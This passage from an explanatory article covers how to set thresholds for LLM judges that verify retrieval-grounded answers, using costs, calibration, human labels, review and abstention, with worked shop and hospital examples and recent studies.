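| Partially supported | 35% | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Wrong | 5% | 2 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Expected cost | | 0.205 | 0.775 | 9.5 | 0.775 |

The shop should accept the answer and the hospital should reject it. If a judge were certain that the answer was partially supported, the shop would still accept it, because its loss from an incomplete reply (0.3) is smaller than its loss from no reply (0.5).

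### Why a judge's stated confidence is not enough

The rule requires a calibrated judge, meaning that about 90% of the answers to which it gives a 90% chance of being good are good. When a judge writes "95% confident", the actual share of good answers may be far from 95%.

According to *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), LLM judges are systematically overconfident. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) examines 490 comparisons between two responses. In one group, the stated probability that the first response was better averaged 69%, but the first response won only 46% of the time. If a shop's judge were equally far off, answers would clear the .67 threshold even though most of them were bad.

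Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured calibration on tasks closer to checking a grounded answer. Ten models judged 2,700 examples from nine datasets, including RAGTruth. With an ordinary rubric, their stated probabilities were off by 8% to 18% on average. Hsiao then told the models that they had been overconfident in the past and had them argue both sides before deciding. This reduced the error to between 3% and 14%, mostly because of the warning. An error of that size might be acceptable for the shop, but not for the hospital, whose threshold is only two percentage points below certainty.

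Some systems use the probability that the model assigns to the word "true" or "false" instead of asking it for a number. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that these probabilities rise above .999 when a judge must return its verdict in a structured format. With three Qwen models, the probabilities tended to be higher when the verdict was wrong.

Telling the judge how serious each kind of error is can also distort its estimate. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) asked four models for the probability that a software patch would fail its tests. They then changed only the stated seriousness of each error and the resulting threshold, making a wrong acceptance ten times as serious as a wrong rejection. The estimates moved by 14 to 17 percentage points on average. Much of this was ordinary variation between runs. The movement was only 2 to 7 points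 more than when the same prompt ran twice, and for one model the excess could be due to chance. But in one set of 80 cases, Mistral's model gave the exact threshold from the prompt as its estimate 37 times, and it never gave that number when the prompt did not contain it.

Kudum and colleagues therefore recommend asking for the risk without mentioning costs, calibrating the result, and applying the threshold in code. Their version of this system accepted 58% to 68% of patches when the costs were equal, but none when the cost ratio was 10 to 1. A high threshold can leave nothing to accept if the judge can't separate good from bad well enough.

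To calibrate a judge, a developer collects human-labeled answers, groups them by the judge's stated confidence and replaces that confidence with the share of answers in the group that people found good. This takes more labels when the threshold is high. Even if every labeled answer in a group is good, the hospital needs 149 of them to be 95% confident that at least 98% of such answers are good. The shop needs only eight to be equally confident that at least two-thirds are good. The labelers must also apply the standard the system will use, because a judge calibrated on tolerant labels will look overconfident under a strict rule.

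### Strictness against tolerance

Setting the costs is harder than doing the arithmetic, and most disputes about strictness are disputes about those costs.

One argument for strictness is that a single false detail can mislead a customer even if everything else is right. "Return postage is free" looks as reliable on the screen as "within 14 days", and readers can't be relied on to catch the error. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people use the Copilot assistant in Microsoft's web browser. Citations made them trust its answers more, but they felt no need to check the citations. When they did check a fact, they often went to the same sources Copilot had used. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) likewise found that people's trust in RAG responses did not always match the responses' quality.

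A defender of tolerance can reply that rejecting the answer also withholds the 14-day limit, which is true and which the customer needs. A customer who gets no answer may guess, or stop using the assistant. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) treats both risks as part of the same problem, in which people accept a system's mistakes when they trust it too much and reject useful output when they trust it too little.

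A good reply in favour of strict verification is that a customer who receives no answer knows it and can ask a member of staff, while a customer who is wrongly told that postage is free learns of the mistake when the bill arrives. This is a reason to set c_A above c_R, but it assumes that staff are available. At night, or when a customer has one day left to return the laptop, a refusal can do as much harm as a mistake.

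A second argument for tolerating partial support concerns the people who review flagged answers. If nearly every flag is false, reviewers may start to ignore all of them. This is plausible, but the evidence is mixed, and some research on product warnings found that they can make people more vigilant. It is more certain that false flags waste reviewers' time. If 0.6% of flags are correct, a reviewer has to read about 167 of them to find one real fault.

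Strictness can answer that the remedy is better flags, not lower standards. One company has tried to reduce false flags without missing serious faults.

### MagicSchool's false alarms

MagicSchool makes AI tools for schools. Its 21 evaluators are judges that each look for one fault, such as bias, flattery or a response that breaks off. Analysts review the flags and decide whether the product needs to change; the judges do not block anything. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) reports that false flags had come to outnumber real ones. When a second model re-examined 140,000 failures from a six-month period, it could not confirm 94% of them.

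The team made three changes:

- It ran most evaluators up to five times on the same response and raised a flag only if every run failed it. A single pass cleared the response.
- It softened the rubrics. Depending on the evaluator, a fault now had to be unambiguous, had to dominate the response, or had to show in the response as a whole instead of matching one item on a checklist.
- It chose the judge model separately for each evaluator.

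The first change amounts to an "any may pass" rule for copies of one judge, so it reduces false flags but can also let more real faults through. In an early trial with three evaluators, increasing the number of runs from one to three cut flags by only about 40%.

All three changes together had a much larger effect. The first four rows below come from 2,482 artificial test cases, and the last from 570 responses that the team had written or generated to contain an obvious, severe fault:

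| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Correct flags | 24 | 43 |
| False flags | 3,978 | 45 |
| Precision (share of flags that were correct) | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Severe faults caught | 73% to 100%, depending on the evaluator | 100% |

False flags therefore fell by 99%. Rohlfs and colleagues did not test the changes separately, but their records suggest that the rubrics mattered most. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the team tuned the evaluators on the same 2,482 cases, and because it checked the earlier flags partly with fixed rules and the later ones entirely by hand.

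The severe cases influenced the design. The team discarded one softened rubric for student safety because it passed a response that ignored a student's message of distress and answered only the academic question.

The results provide little evidence about partial support. Only one of the 21 evaluators checks for ungrounded claims, and one other checks whether a response addresses every request. After the changes, the grounding evaluator flagged none of the 2,482 cases, and all 20 of the completeness evaluator's flags were false. The team had also removed borderline cases from the severe set, so the fact that the evaluators caught all 570 severe cases does not show how they treat an answer that omits a caveat or a fee.

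Failing a response only when a fault dominates it is one of the softer rules, and it would be a bad choice for grounded answers. The invented postage would pass because it takes up one short sentence. MagicSchool did not use that rule for its grounding evaluator. Rohlfs and colleagues warn that flagging a response only when every judge fails it would be unsuitable for moderation that protects users directly.

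### Why the threshold needs human labels

MagicSchool ran the same judge several times. Different judges can also vote, but Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* that a developer cannot use a vote to determine where to set the threshold.

Five verifiers checked whether cited passages supported the claims in AI-written answers about scientific literature. Depending on the verifier, about 3% to 18% of the same citations were marked as unsupported. Much of the difference came from strict verifiers rejecting good citations. On a separate set with human labels, the strictest verifier recognized only 25% of supported claims, and the most lenient recognized 90%.

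Three of the verifiers score each citation, and on the human-labeled set their scores separated supported from unsupported claims about equally well. They therefore differed mainly in how high a score they required to count a claim as supported. On 300 citations from the AI-written answers, the three largely agreed about which were supported (0.90 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement) but agreed much less about which to flag (0.27 to 0.30).

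If a jury averages these verdicts or takes a majority vote, it sets another threshold for how much support an answer needs, and nothing shows that this threshold is right. Goo and colleagues argue that only human-verified labels can show this. They did not test a jury, but their argument is compatible with using one. A jury may still sort answers better than its individual members do, and a developer can calibrate its combined score on human labels as easily as a single judge's.

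Their own method starts with citations that people have labeled unsupported. With 99 of these and a target of catching 90%, the developer sets the threshold at the 90th lowest verifier score. The system flags every new citation that scores at or below it. If new unsupported citations resemble the labeled ones, the system will flag each with a probability of at least 90%. This guarantee covers only unsupported citations, so the number of supported ones flagged depends on how well the verifier separates the two.

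The resemblance matters because a threshold set on easy cases can miss harder ones. Goo and colleagues first set the threshold using unrelated passages from the same paper, which are easy to recognize as unsupportive. It caught 90% of similar cases but only 37% of a harder set, in which the passage was on topic but contradicted the claim. Raising the threshold to catch 90% of the harder cases increased the share of all citations flagged in the AI-written answers from 3% to 6% to about 46%. The claim "The 15% fee always applies" is much closer to the harder cases. Goo and colleagues advise developers to label about 200 citations from their own system before setting a threshold.

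### Between accepting and rejecting

So far the system has had to accept or reject the answer as it stands, which makes the conflict between strictness and tolerance look worse than it is. The system can also respond in at least five other ways, each suited to a different fault.

**Deleting the unsupported claim** works if the rest of the answer can stand alone. Without the sentence about free postage, the laptop answer is complete and correct. But if the system deletes "The 15% fee always applies", the customer no longer learns that there is a fee. An adequacy judge should therefore check the answer again after any deletion.

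Goo and colleagues' system first looks for another retrieved passage that supports a claim, and changes the citation if the verifier approves. Otherwise, it marks the sentence as unverified instead of deleting it. Most of the claims that deserved a flag had no support in any retrieved passage.

The assistant can state a gap in the evidence, for example by writing, "The returns policy does not say who pays for postage." This is honest only if the evidence lacks that information. If the policy gives the fee and the answer omits it, the assistant should add the fee.

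Retrieving again may find the shop's delivery page and answer the question about postage. It can't help when the model misread evidence that was already sufficient.

**Abstain.** The system gives no answer and says so. This is safer than a false answer but loses everything that was right.

**Send the answer to a person.** Suppose a review costs c_V and the reviewer is always right. Review is then cheaper than accepting when c_V is less than (1 − p) × c_A, and cheaper than rejecting when c_V is less than p × c_R. If a review costs half as much as losing a good answer, these are the resulting ranges of p:

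| | Reject | Review | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, 2 to 1 | Below .50 | .50 to .75 | Above .75 |
| Hospital, 50 to 1 | Below .50 | .50 to .99 | Above .99 |

The shop needs staff only for doubtful answers, while the hospital needs a pharmacist for almost everything it doesn't reject.

*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) tested a simpler version, in which the system either accepts an answer or sends it for review. If accepting a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a review carries a penalty of c, the system should accept when p, the probability that the answer is correct, is at least 1 − c. On grade-school math problems, with a review penalty of 0.20, one method accepted 77% of a Qwen model's answers, and 5.1% of those accepted were wrong. The average penalty was 0.085, compared with 0.20 for reviewing everything. In another test, with a review penalty of 0.05, the method accepted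 fewer than 1% of a Llama model's answers, and its average penalty was slightly higher than that of reviewing them all.

A reviewer also needs the right passages. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) describes a method that gives the reviewer one set of passages that appear to support a claim and another that appear to refute it. In one example, the claim is that there were fewer than 40,626 confirmed coronavirus cases on a certain date. One version of a Wikipedia paragraph gives 40,625, which supports the claim, and another gives 40,627, which refutes it. The method guarantees that each set will include at least one relevant passage at a chosen rate, provided the search found one and new claims resemble the calibration data, but the verdict could still be wrong.

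### Retrieving before abstaining

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, combine two of these responses and set a limit on errors. Their judge decides whether an answer to a factual question is correct, using two thresholds:

1. The judge gives a verdict from its own knowledge. The system measures its uncertainty from the probabilities of "true" and "false", and keeps the verdict if the uncertainty is at or below the first threshold.
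2. Otherwise, the system searches the web and the judge decides again with the results. The system keeps the new verdict if its uncertainty is at or below the second threshold.
3. If the judge is still too uncertain, the system abstains and marks the case for human review.

The developer chooses a maximum error rate for the verdicts that the system keeps, such as 20%. A program then tries many pairs of thresholds on a set of labeled answers. For each pair, it counts the verdicts kept and the errors among them, then calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be. For example, 20 errors in 200 verdicts is an observed rate of 10%, but the 95% upper limit is about 14%. A pair with this result would satisfy a maximum of 15% but not 10%. The program chooses the qualifying pair that keeps the most verdicts.

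The table shows the share of verdicts kept when Qwen3-8B both answered and judged the questions:

| Questions | No search, 20% maximum | With search, 20% maximum | With search, 5% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 12% |
| Natural Questions | 7% | 82% | 0% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 0% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 0% |

Searching let the system keep far more verdicts, though not all of the gain came from the evidence. On HotpotQA, the judge kept 57% of its verdicts when it received the second prompt without search results. Asking the judge to check its own verdict raised the share only from 5% to 7%.

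In every test, the average error rate stayed at or below the chosen maximum. However, the mathematical guarantee covers only a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, while the program picks the best of many pairs using the same data. Badshah and colleagues also give a corrected version that accounts for this search, though they consider the correction much too cautious. With the maximum error rate set at 20%, it kept 93% of verdicts on TriviaQA but only 30% on HotpotQA and 5% on Natural Questions.

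A shop would have to adapt the method, because the judge checks whether an answer is true and could approve a claim that the shop's policy does not support. To check grounded answers, the judge would start with the retrieved passages and search the shop's own documents when uncertain.

The limit also gives equal weight to approving a bad answer and failing a good one. A hospital that considers the first error 50 times worse would need a separate limit on the share of bad answers among those it accepts. That limit would still apply only to the average. If 2% of accepted answers are bad overall, the least certain of them could be bad much more often, so an average limit of 2% is weaker than a threshold of .98 for each answer.

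### The laptop answers again

For a shop that can revise its answers, most of the partially supported ones no longer force a choice between accepting and rejecting:

| Answer | Best response | If the system cannot revise |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Accept | Accept |
| Fee left out | Add the fee and its exemption from the policy | Accept only if a surprise fee costs less than giving no answer |
| Free postage added | Delete the claim, or search for the postage rules | Reject, or send to staff |
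| Overstated | Restore "unless the laptop is faulty" | Reject, or send to staff |
| "Use it for a week" | Quote the policy on opened laptops | Send to staff |
| Non-answer | Write a new answer from the same passage | Reject |

The second column depends on the shop's costs. On a $1,000 laptop, the fee left out of the answer is $150, and a customer may care more about that than about the delay of asking staff. On a $20 cable under the same policy, the fee is $3, and the shop could reasonably accept the short answer. If a hospital's answer leaves out the lower dose for patients with kidney disease, the hospital should hold the answer back until someone adds it.

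"Use it for a week" is different because no further evidence will settle it. Somebody at the shop has to decide whether a customer who may open a laptop may also use it for a week. The shop can then add the decision to its policy, where the judge can check later answers against it.
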